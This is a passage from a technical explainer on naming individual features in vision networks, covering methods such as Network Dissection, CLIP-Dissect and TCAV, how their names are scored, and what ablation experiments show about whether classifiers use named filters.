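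Broden's merged labels can prevent Network Dissection from naming a filter accurately. A pixel outlined as "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", as "leg" and as a colour, but Broden has no "cat leg" label. If cats' legs make up 10% of all leg pixels and 15% of all cat pixels, a filter that marks every cat's leg and nothing else scores 0.10 for "leg" and 0.15 for "cat", so Network Dissection names it "cat" even though it detects the part perfectly. Something similar may have happened in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, where the method named one filter "cat" and people named it "animal faces". An explanation of a dog photograph that cited this "cat" filter would confuse readers.

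The name can also depend on the threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe one filter that responds to horses and another that responds to paintings. With a looser threshold, which includes weaker activations, the best match for both was "brown". The researchers chose the tight threshold because it brings out specific concepts, and "horse" is more informative than "brown". But the horse filter may activate only moderately in an ordinary photograph, and then "brown" could be the better description.

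A filter's name may also no longer fit after the network is trained further. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network to recognise scenes, only 139 of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer kept the same name. One filter that had detected white dogs ended up detecting waterfalls.

### Combining words with AND, OR and NOT

The filter that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' annotators found for wheels, legs and paws can be described by the formula "wheel OR leg OR paw", but not by a single word. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for such formulas in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 of Broden's concepts. Their program finds the ten single words with the highest IoU, tries extending each with every other word, keeps the ten best results and repeats. If a new word can follow OR, AND or AND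 NOT, each round compares about 33,000 formulas.

With one word per filter, the method is the same as Network Dissection, and the average IoU was 0.059. With up to ten words, it rose to 0.099. Allowing more words could not lower the score, since the program can always keep the shorter formula. Even with the longer formulas, the marked and described areas shared only about a tenth of their combined area, so much of what these filters do remained undescribed.

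The formulas are most useful for exposing a poor single-word name. Network Dissection labelled one filter "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-word formula had an IoU of 0.17 and included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields. The filter responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the single word with the highest overlap.

Mu and Andreas read the formulas for a random sample of 128 filters and looked at the pictures. They judged that 69% of the filters had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic. They needed the pictures to judge this. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" sounds like a list of unrelated things, but its filter detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Of the 88 meaningful filters, 28 had formulas like this, whose words had no obvious connection, so a person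 still has to look at the pictures and supply the missing name.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) acknowledges that such formulas capture polysemantic filters only partially. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses the missing labels by having a model, rather than people, outline the concepts. A user who sees the rails can add "vertical rails" to the list and run the search again. But the model's consistent mistakes can now affect the names, as they did in Schmalwasser and colleagues' concept layers. If the model always outlines the shadow along with the leg, a shadow filter may be named "leg".

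### Names from an open vocabulary

Network Dissection and the original formula search both need pictures with outlined concepts, as *CoSy* (2024), a paper on scoring the descriptions of features, points out. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) removes this requirement. It takes any list of words and any collection of pictures, and uses CLIP to score how well each word matches each picture:

P(i, j) = I(i) · T(j)

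Here I(i) is the list of numbers CLIP computes for picture i, and T(j) is the list for word j. For each picture, the method averages the filter's feature map into one number. The filter is named after the word whose CLIP scores across the pictures follow these averages most closely. Suppose a filter's averages over four pictures are 9, 8, 1 and 0. If CLIP gives "leg" high scores on the first two pictures only, and "grass" high scores on the first and third, the filter is called "leg".

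CLIP-Dissect averages the activation over the whole picture, which discards its location. It can therefore distinguish a leg from a tail only if the collection includes enough photographs that show one without the other. Network Dissection can distinguish them in the same photograph because they occupy different pixels.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) does away with the word list as well. Its method, MILAN, writes a phrase for each feature. *MAMI* (2024), a later captioning method, gives the quantity that MILAN maximises as

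log p(d | E) − log p(d)

where E is the set of example pictures for the feature and d is a description. The first term favours descriptions that fit the examples, and the second penalises those that are common anyway. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.3 given the examples and 0.1 in general, while "animal leg" has 0.06 and 0.002. "Animal" is three times as likely as usual and "animal leg" is 30 times as likely, so MILAN chooses "animal leg", although "animal" is the safer description of any one picture.

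This favours specific names, sometimes too much. A phrase with a probability of 0.001 given the examples and 0.00001 in general would beat both, because the examples make it 100 times more likely, even though it hardly ever fits. The examples are the pictures that activate the feature most, so "dog leg" could win for a filter that responds to all legs if its strongest examples happen to show dogs.

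### Contrasting similar pictures

One remedy is to look at pictures that almost activate the feature. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) take the 30 pictures that activate a feature most strongly. From the pictures that activate it less than average, they pair each of the 30 with the one most similar to it according to CLIP. If the strongest pictures show cats in cartons and their partners show cats without cartons, the feature probably responds to the carton.

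The method uses these pairs to correct the name. With φ⁺ for CLIP's list of numbers for a strong picture and φ⁻ for its partner, both scaled to length 1, it computes

v = φ⁺ − γ (φ⁺ · φ⁻) φ⁻

which removes what the two pictures share. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The method then adds up the results for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the phrase that matches the total best.

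In a simplified case with one direction for "carton" and another for "cat", a strong picture might be (0.6, 0.8), which best matches "cat". The partner shows only a cat, so it is (0, 1), and the two share a component of 0.8 along the "cat" direction. Removing all of that component from the strong picture leaves (0.6, 0), which best matches "carton".

Bouanani and colleagues also used the pairs to get better candidate phrases. They showed a vision-language model nine strong pictures and their nine partners and asked it for concepts that appeared in the first set but not the second. They added its answers to a list of ImageNet class names.

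The comparison used an image generator to make pictures of what each name describes, then measured how strongly the feature responded to them, as a percentage of its maximum on real photographs. Two other methods were included. SemanticLens averages the images that activate a feature strongly, without subtracting anything, and Linear Explanations fits the feature's whole range of activations. The table gives the results for the 200 filters with the highest average activation in each of two convolutional networks.

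| Method | ResNet-50, class names only | ResNet-50, with contrastive suggestions | ResNet-101, class names only | ResNet-101, with contrastive suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 38.9% | 36.2% | 40.3% |
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 34.1% | 35.3% | 39.8% |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.9% |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4% | 41.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |

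Across these networks and two sparse autoencoders, the new method's scores were, in relative terms, 6% higher than CLIP-Dissect's, 14% higher than SemanticLens's and about 11% higher than Linear Explanations'. On ResNet-101, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is only about one percentage point. Better candidate phrases often mattered more than the method of choosing between them. They raised CLIP-Dissect's score on ResNet-50 by almost eight points, although suggestions based on the strong pictures alone would have raised it by about five.

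Linear Explanations did better on another measure, the correlation between a feature's activation on real photographs and how well the name fits them. It scored 0.28 against 0.26, though neither correlation is high. The researchers note that its training suits this measure. Still, for ordinary photographs the whole range of activations matters more than the highest ones.

Subtracting too much can also produce bad names. For an autoencoder feature that responds to elephants, the partner pictures showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and the resulting name was "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With γ at 0.5, the name was "African elephant". On photographs of skin lesions, CLIP's embeddings of the strong pictures and their partners were nearly identical, and full subtraction gave worse names than any other method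 until the researchers added suggested phrases.

The method may similarly give a part too broad a name. If a filter responds only to dogs' legs, its partner pictures may show dogs lying down with their legs hidden. Both pictures contain a dog, so the method subtracts "dog" and leaves "leg", which is too broad. Bouanani and colleagues mention this risk for a feature that detects cats in cartons, which the method might reduce to "carton". An investigator would have to look at pictures of horses to learn that the filter does not respond to their legs.

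### Where wrong names come from

The most obvious cause of a wrong name is a gap in the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues describe a filter for the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for, and a filter for the leg of a wooden stool, which would score low for "chair". Both filters may go unnamed, which doesn't mislead anyone, but a near miss such as "bullring" is worse because it looks like a correct name.

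Open vocabularies have gaps too. Bouanani and colleagues' method labelled a ResNet-101 filter that responds to wooded scenery "cedar of Lebanon", but pictures of that tree activated the filter at only 7% of its maximum. After the vision-language model generated the label "natural forest setting", the method selected that instead, and the figure rose to 25%.

The gap is most misleading when the vocabulary contains only parts. In the invented example of the dog classifier that relies on grass, a program might have only "face", "legs" and "tail" to choose from when naming the grass filter. Because the feature map is coarse, the marked area would spill over the dog's paws, and "legs" would get the highest IoU. The system would then explain the classifier's decision by the dog's legs, although the classifier relied on the grass.

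A second problem is that parts and their surroundings appear together in the pictures used for naming. If 95 of the 100 photographs used to name a filter show legs on grass, "leg" and "grass" fit those 95 equally well, and only the other five can show which is right. Outlines can separate a leg from the grass, but not from its own fur. SemanticLens, which works without outlines, labelled one ResNet-50 filter "resort area", while the contrastive method labelled it "thatch palm", a tree that often grows at resorts. The contrastive method needs suitable partner pictures, and some kinds, such as photographs of dogs with no head visible, are rare. Bouanani and colleagues warn that a small or specialised collection may not contain any suitable ones.

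A feature can be most active in one part of a picture because of something in another part. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in a CLIP vision transformer, a network whose layers can combine information from anywhere in the picture. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, so anyone naming it from that patch would have called it "floor". They traced the activation back through the network with an attribution method and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

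To check the tracing, Han and colleagues started with a blank picture and restored patches of the original, the most important first. The feature's activation recovered faster when they used the attribution method's order than when they started with the brightest patches. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that were bright in the wrong place were rare in the early layers but made up about 14% of those in layer 22.

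That percentage shouldn't be applied to convolutional networks, where an activation can depend only on its receptive field. But late in a network, the receptive field can cover most of the dog. Network Dissection places each activation at the centre of its receptive field, without regressors like those Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained to move a detection to the right spot. If a filter's activation is strongest over a dog's legs because of the head above them, both the program and a person looking at the highlighted patch are likely to label the filter "leg".

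## How to test whether a name is right

Anyone who calls a filter "leg" is predicting that it will be active on pictures with legs and inactive on pictures without them. Researchers can test this prediction on new pictures, but they have scored such predictions in many ways, and some of the most common scores favour wrong names. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought the tests from 19 studies into one framework and compared 18 scores.

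### Two lists of numbers

The framework uses a collection of pictures and two lists, each with one number per picture. The activation vector records the feature's activation on each picture. The concept vector has a 1 for each picture that shows the named thing and a 0 for each that doesn't, or a fraction if raters disagree. A score compares the two lists and should be higher for a better name.

The concept labels can come from an annotated collection, paid raters or a model such as CLIP. The test should use different pictures from those used to choose the name. Network Dissection, for example, picks the name with the highest IoU on its own collection, so the IoU measured there will tend to overstate how well the name fits.

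Many scores treat a feature as simply on or off, with a threshold such as the top 5% of its activations. IoU, applied here to sets of pictures, is one of them. Two others are

recall = shared / active

precision = shared / with the concept

where "active" is the number of pictures that activate the feature, "with the concept" is the number that show the named thing, and "shared" is the number that do both.

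Oikarinen and colleagues treat the name as the prediction and the feature's activity as the truth, so recall here is the share of pictures that activate the feature that also contain the concept. Many other researchers, including Klotz and colleagues, treat the feature as a detector of the concept and call this quantity precision. IoU and F1 are the same under both conventions.

Correlation needs no threshold, because it uses the activations themselves:

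correlation = (1/n) Σ (a(i) − μ_a)(c(i) − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here a(i) and c(i) are the two numbers for picture i, n is the number of pictures, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. The result is 1 if the two lists rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

### One filter and four names

Suppose a filter is active on 20 of 100 pictures and has four candidate names. To keep the arithmetic simple, the correlations below also treat the filter as either on or off.

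| Name | Pictures with the concept | Shared with the filter | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Leg | 50 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Dog leg | 16 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Dog hind leg | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

"Animal" scores highest on recall, because every picture that activates the filter contains an animal. The 40 animal pictures that don't activate it have no effect on the score. "Dog hind leg" scores highest on precision, because every picture that contains one activates the filter, but these pictures account for only a quarter of the filter's activity. "Dog leg" scores highest on both IoU and correlation. Of the 21 pictures that contain a dog leg or activate the filter, 15 do both.

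The usual way to check a name is to show people the pictures that activate a feature most and ask whether the name fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. The raters never see the 40 animals that leave the filter inactive, so they have no reason to reject "animal" or even "living thing". In a test of this kind, people accepted 75% of Network Dissection's names for part filters, but some of those names may still be too broad.

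### Removing and adding labels at random

To find out which scores have these biases, Oikarinen and colleagues started with a good name for each feature and damaged its labels in two ways. The missing-labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random pictures until about twice as many pictures have it, which imitates a name that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

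The researchers ran both tests on real features from vision and language networks, and on simulated features that matched a concept perfectly. They counted a score as falling only if it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passed if it fell in more than 90% of cases in every test. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real features.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Passed all tests |
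|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

Only five of the 18 scores passed, and they are marked "Yes". AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is closely related to the average precision that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used for part detectors. Cosine similarity is like correlation, except that it doesn't subtract the means first.

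Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Accuracy is the share of pictures on which the name and the feature agree. If a feature is active on one picture in 1,000, a name that never applies to anything is 99.9% accurate. Broadening a perfect name to cover twice as many pictures lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points when the feature is active on a tenth of the pictures, but by only 0.1 points when it is active on a thousandth. AUC, the chance that a random active picture has a higher concept value than a random inactive one (ties count as half), has the same weakness. This matters for sparse autoencoders, whose features are designed to be active rarely.

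Some researchers save money by combining the pictures that activate a feature most strongly with a random sample. With 25 of each, correlation failed the extra-labels test because half of the pictures still strongly activated the feature.

Naming errors are usually more systematic than random labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one ImageNet network using real categories. They replaced a class with the next larger category containing it, or a category with its largest subclass. The same five scores passed.

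### Why passing isn't enough

Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes them but can still fail to pick out correct names. The researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of features whose concepts were known, which makes no real difference to a network because the next layer's constants can cancel it out. They then measured how reliably each score ranked correct names above incorrect ones. Cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04 on this measure, while every other score stayed the same.

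The same thing happens to the dog-leg filter. With activations of 1 and 0, its cosine similarity is 0.84 with "dog leg" and 0.58 with "animal". If the activations become 2 and 1, the similarities are 0.61 and 0.82, so "animal" becomes the better match. Every picture now has some activation, which favours names that apply to many pictures.

The researchers also compared the scores on a wider set of features with known concepts. Most were units in a network's final layer, where the right name is the class name. On the same measure, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Precision reached 0.80, nearly as high as IoU, although it had failed the missing-labels test. The researchers caution that features in the middle of a network may behave differently.

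No score can distinguish between two names that have the same labels, as "leg" and "grass" would in a collection where the two always appear together.

### Affordable labels for the whole collection

Testing a name on only the top-activating pictures is cheap because nobody has to label the others. Measuring correlation requires a label for every picture, which Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate would cost about $600 for one feature and one name, with three raters per picture.

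Labelling a small random sample of pictures doesn't work well, because the concept may not appear in any of them. The researchers therefore use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to guess where the concept appears, and favour pictures for which both this guess and the feature's activation are far from average. They then correct for this, so a picture that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. In a trial with real raters on five ResNet-50 features, this method was about as accurate as a random sample 30 times the size.

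Raters also make mistakes, at a rate of about 13% in the trial. Suppose legs appear in 10 pictures out of 1,000. One rater would correctly report about 9 of them, but would also report legs in about 129 pictures that have none. The researchers combine several answers with Bayes' rule:

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × (0.87/0.13)^(yes − no)

where "yes" and "no" count the raters who gave each answer. With a prior probability of 1%, three votes of yes give a probability of about 75%, while two against one give only about 6%. A majority vote would have counted the concept as present both times.

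Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations, which describes a feature as a weighted sum of concepts, produced the best names overall. Two of the researchers developed that method, but it also did best on correlation in Bouanani and colleagues' comparison.

### Generating pictures of the name

Another way to get labelled pictures is to generate them from the name, as Bouanani and colleagues did. *CoSy* compares the feature's activations on such pictures with those for a control set of ordinary photographs. It uses two scores. AUC is here the share of all possible pairs in which the generated picture activates the feature more than the control does. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), is

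MAD = (mean for generated pictures − mean for controls) / standard deviation of controls

Suppose the controls have activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and two generated pictures of legs have activations of 1.5 and 3. The generated picture has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.875, and the MAD is about 1.5. A random name should have an AUC of about 0.5 and a MAD of about 0.

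The researchers checked this on 50 final-layer units from each of four networks. Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random names. The units also responded about as strongly to generated pictures as to photographs of the same class. However, telling "submarine" from a random word is much easier than telling "leg" from "dog leg". Units in earlier layers might also react differently to generated pictures.

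When *CoSy* compared naming methods on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's names scored 0.95 and MILAN's scored 0.44, no better than random names. MILAN's names included "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean the names were wrong. All the methods did worse in the lower layers of ResNet-18.

Both of these scores fail the missing-labels test. This AUC measures how well the feature separates the two sets of pictures, so it has the opposite bias to the AUC in the table above. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels, since many control photographs may contain the concept even though they were not generated from its name. A score that ignores missing labels avoids this problem, but it also cannot distinguish the right name from one that is too narrow.

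The dog-leg filter illustrates the bias. Suppose the 100 pictures serve as controls and the generated pictures activate the filter as often as photographs of the same thing. All the generated hind legs then activate the filter more strongly than the 80 inactive controls do, for an AUC of 0.80. Only 15 in 16 of the generated dog legs activate it, for an AUC of 0.75. The narrower name, "hind leg", therefore scores higher, although it leaves out most of what the filter detects. Similarly, a polysemantic unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs could get a high score for "cat leg" alone.

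Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated pictures, measuring recall with human raters, and combining the two into an F1 score. For the dog-leg filter, the score is 0.83 for "dog leg", 0.50 for "animal" and 0.40 for "dog hind leg".

### Searching for names that score higher

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use generated pictures to find names as well as to test them. The search begins with ten ImageNet class names, five of which the feature responds to strongly and five chosen at random. Each round then has three steps:

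1. A language model reads the names tried so far, with their scores, and proposes a new one.
2. An image generator makes five pictures of it.
3. The feature's average activation on these pictures becomes the new name's score.

After ten rounds, the language model also generates a summary of the three best names, and the method keeps the highest-scoring name. For one ResNet-50 feature, the best starting names were "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. In the third round, the language model generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

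LINE's names had an average AUC of 0.95 across six networks on *CoSy*'s test, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect's. The comparison favours LINE because LINE selects names by how strongly generated pictures activate the feature, and it used the same image generator as the test. When LINE used a different generator, its AUC was 0.93.

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither AUC nor MAD passes all the sanity checks. They therefore also measured the correlation between each feature's activations on ordinary photographs and SigLIP's estimate of how well the name fits each photograph. LINE again did best on average, but its correlation was only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for the next-best method. LINE's search had raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, but keeping the best of the ten starting names already gave a correlation of 0.045. SigLIP's mistakes may have lowered all these correlations,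 but they still suggest that a name can score very well on generated pictures and predict little about the feature's activations on ordinary photographs.

### Editing the named thing out of a photograph

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested names by editing photographs. They started with photographs that strongly activated a ResNet-50 feature, used an image-editing model to remove whatever the feature was named after, and measured the activation again. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding feature's activation almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of the feature named after it.

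Editing an image can separate things that always appear together. If a filter named "leg" actually responds to grass, painting out a dog's legs but leaving the lawn should hardly change the filter's activation. However, names that are too broad can pass this test. If a filter responds to dog legs, removing the whole dog would also stop it from activating, so the name "animal" would pass. Names that are too narrow can pass a test that uses generated pictures, so the two tests are more useful together than either is alone.

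Zaigrajew and colleagues report that the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed something unrelated, so a person had to inspect the results. For one feature, the activation rose after one of six edits. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution from the originals, which may lower activations artificially. A fall in activation could therefore come from the edit rather than from the missing object. One check would be to remove an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph, which should leave the activation roughly unchanged.

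These results are individual examples, and the clearest involve whole objects. Legs would probably be harder to test, because a picture of a standing dog without legs is unnatural, and redrawing the dog lying down also changes its outline and shadow.

### What a correct name leaves unproved

Oikarinen and colleagues divide a network into two parts at the feature. The first runs from the picture to the feature's activation, and the second runs from the activations of that feature and the others to the output. A name like "dog leg" describes only the first part. Describing the second would mean explaining how the output changes when the feature's activation changes. The researchers consider explaining the second part equally important, and say that not doing so is possibly the most significant limitation of their framework.

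Every test described here measures only a feature's activation. The editing experiment that Zaigrajew and colleagues call a causal analysis tests what makes the feature activate, but not what effect the feature has. Even if an edit changed the class score, the feature might not be responsible, because edits, like Sharma's blurring, also affect other features.

The face, leg and tail detectors of the invented network that recognises dogs by grass could pass all of these tests.

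## Whether the classifier uses the features it has

To claim that a decision depended on a leg filter is to claim that the score for "dog" would have been lower if the filter had not activated and the rest of its layer had stayed the same. To test this, an investigator has to intervene in the network or follow the weights that lead out of the filter.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

Ablation is the simplest intervention. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues averaged the drop in the class score when they set a filter in AlexNet to zero, and found about nine decisive filters per class.

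The average effect of zeroing a filter can be misleading about a single picture. Suppose zeroing a leg filter lowers the dog score by 4 for the quarter of dogs that are standing and by nothing for the rest. The average drop is 1, but the explanation "because of its legs" is false for every dog that isn't standing. A drop in the score also doesn't always affect the decision. If the leg filter supports "dog" and "cat" equally, zeroing it lowers both scores by the same amount, and the choice between them stays the same.

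Some researchers therefore measure probabilities instead. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* defines a unit's importance as the average absolute change in the probability of the true class over 20 pictures, so a unit that lowers this probability can rank as high as one that raises it.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested which units matter to a VGG16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They named the 512 units in its last convolutional layer using a version of Network Dissection in which another network outlined the concepts. For each scene, they then zeroed one unit at a time, without retraining, and measured how accurately the network still distinguished that scene from all the others, a test on which guessing gives 50%. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal lowered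 accuracy most detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ranked the units on training pictures and measured these accuracies on others, so the results don't come from picking units that happened to matter on the test pictures. The four named units account for 17.4 of the 31.4 points by which the intact network beats guessing. The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

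This is good evidence that the network recognises ski resorts largely by units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. But these are objects in a scene, not parts of an object, and the experiment tests how the units affect classification without checking that their names are accurate. A unit named "snow" may also respond to white skies, and zeroing it removes both responses. Bau and colleagues kept Network Dissection's low IoU threshold of 0.04, so a unit can be named "snow" even if much of its response falls outside snow.

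### Selective units that seem not to matter

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had cast doubt on studying single units at all. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. A score of 1 means only one class activates the unit, and 0 means all classes activate it equally.

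The researchers then zeroed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall error grew. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, selectivity correlated only weakly with this increase in error (0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective filters were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

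This result is weaker evidence about part detectors than it may seem, because a part can belong to many classes. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. A hypothetical filter with an activation of 1 for every animal with visible legs and 0 for every vehicle would be a perfect leg detector, but its class selectivity would be only about 0.29 if all the animals showed their legs. Morcos and colleagues point out that they didn't measure selectivity for features of this kind.

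They also measured damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in the total. Gains in other classes can also hide a loss. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes earlier work in which removing selective units hurt some classes but helped others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

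Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of the overall damage from removing it, but they found it a good predictor of the damage to the worst-affected class. How well a unit matched a named concept predicted that damage less well, apparently because units that match concepts contribute to many classes, as one would expect of part detectors.

One of their examples does involve a part. Removing a unit that responds to wheels from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet lowered accuracy most for classes in which wheels are an important part. Such examples need some caution, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class. Each photograph therefore accounts for two percentage points of a class's accuracy, and the worst-affected of 1,000 classes will usually show some loss by chance. Chance doesn't explain the general pattern, though. In the scene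 network, removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

### Backups and unnatural activations

When zeroing a filter changes nothing, the network may not be using it, or another filter may be doing the same job. The earlier network that needs any two of its three part features is an example of the second case. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suggest that studies of selectivity may disagree because they rely on removing single units.

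Training can encourage this kind of redundancy. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could become robust to this by copying information from one unit to several others. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, a face-recognition network also lost only a little accuracy when 10% of the units in every layer were randomly zeroed. It failed completely only when 70% to 90% of the units were off.

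Removing groups of units can expose the backups, but there are far too many groups to test them all. A layer with 512 units contains about 2.8 billion different sets of four. Zhou and colleagues instead removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose loss did the most further damage. This method may never find a pair of perfect substitutes, because removing either one alone does no damage.

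A large drop can also be misleading, because the filter's activation may never be zero in practice. Suppose a filter's activation is 6 when a tail is visible and 4 when it isn't, and the dog score includes 2 × (activation − 5). The score is then 4 higher when the tail is visible. Zeroing the filter lowers the score by 12 when the tail is visible and by 8 when it isn't, so the filter seems to matter greatly even in pictures with no visible tail.

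Setting the filter to its average value of 5 would avoid this problem, but averages don't suit every filter. Suppose a filter is usually at zero but reaches 10 for the one picture in five that shows a leg. Its average is 2, and setting it to 2 gives the rest of the network weak evidence of a leg in every picture. Morcos and colleagues found that zeros did significantly less damage than averages in CIFAR-10 networks, so they used zeros. The right choice probably depends on the filter. Even if zero is a normal value for each filter, zeroing several at once can produce a combination that no photograph would, such as a dog's fur and tail with no body.

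A useful control is to remove a different set of units and check that the damage changes as expected. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports such a comparison between face-selective and scene-selective units, whose removal caused different, predictable deficits. If zeroing leg units harms recognition of furniture as much as recognition of dogs, the cause may be general disruption.

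Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn a feature. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks don't need selective units to perform well and sometimes perform better without them. But an explanation concerns the network that made the decision, so it may cite a leg filter which that network uses, even if a different network could have worked without one.

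### Sensitivity along a concept direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, test a concept by adding a tiny amount of it instead of removing it. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), starts with a concept direction v of length 1, learned from random pictures and pictures that contain the concept.

Let f(x) be the activations of a layer on picture x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit for one class. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit rises as each activation rises. If an experimenter moves the activations a small distance ε along v, then

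h(f(x) + εv) ≈ h(f(x)) + ε · (∇h · v)

The sensitivity of the class to the concept on this picture is therefore

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures in the class for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues learn the direction many times, typically 500, using a new set of random pictures for comparison each time. They accept the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. A single score is weak evidence in the last layer before the logits, for example. The logit is a fixed weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the gradient is the same for every picture, and every direction scores exactly 0 or 1 unless it has no effect. Repetition helps because a meaningless direction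 should score 0 about as often as 1, while a meaningful one should keep getting the same score.

TCAV gave sensible results for well-known networks. For example, it found that red was important for classifying fire engines and stripes for classifying zebras. Kim and colleagues also made a data set for which they roughly knew how much each concept mattered, and the TCAV scores followed the known answers closely.

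However, passing the test doesn't mean the concept matters much. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.3, an average score of 0.55 would be 3.7 standard errors above 0.5 and would pass easily. The score also ignores the size of the effect. In the invented classifier that relies on grass, legs have a weight of 0.1 and grass has a weight of 2.5, so a small step towards "legs" raises the logit for every picture. Legs therefore get a perfect score of 1, the same as grass, although they contribute only 0.2 to a logit of 5.6. Kim and colleagues mention that one could measure the size of S(x) instead of only its sign.

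Even the size can be wrong if the direction mixes concepts. Suppose the example pictures of legs mostly show dogs on lawns, and the learned direction is 0.8 along "legs" and 0.6 along "grass". Then

S = 0.1 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.58

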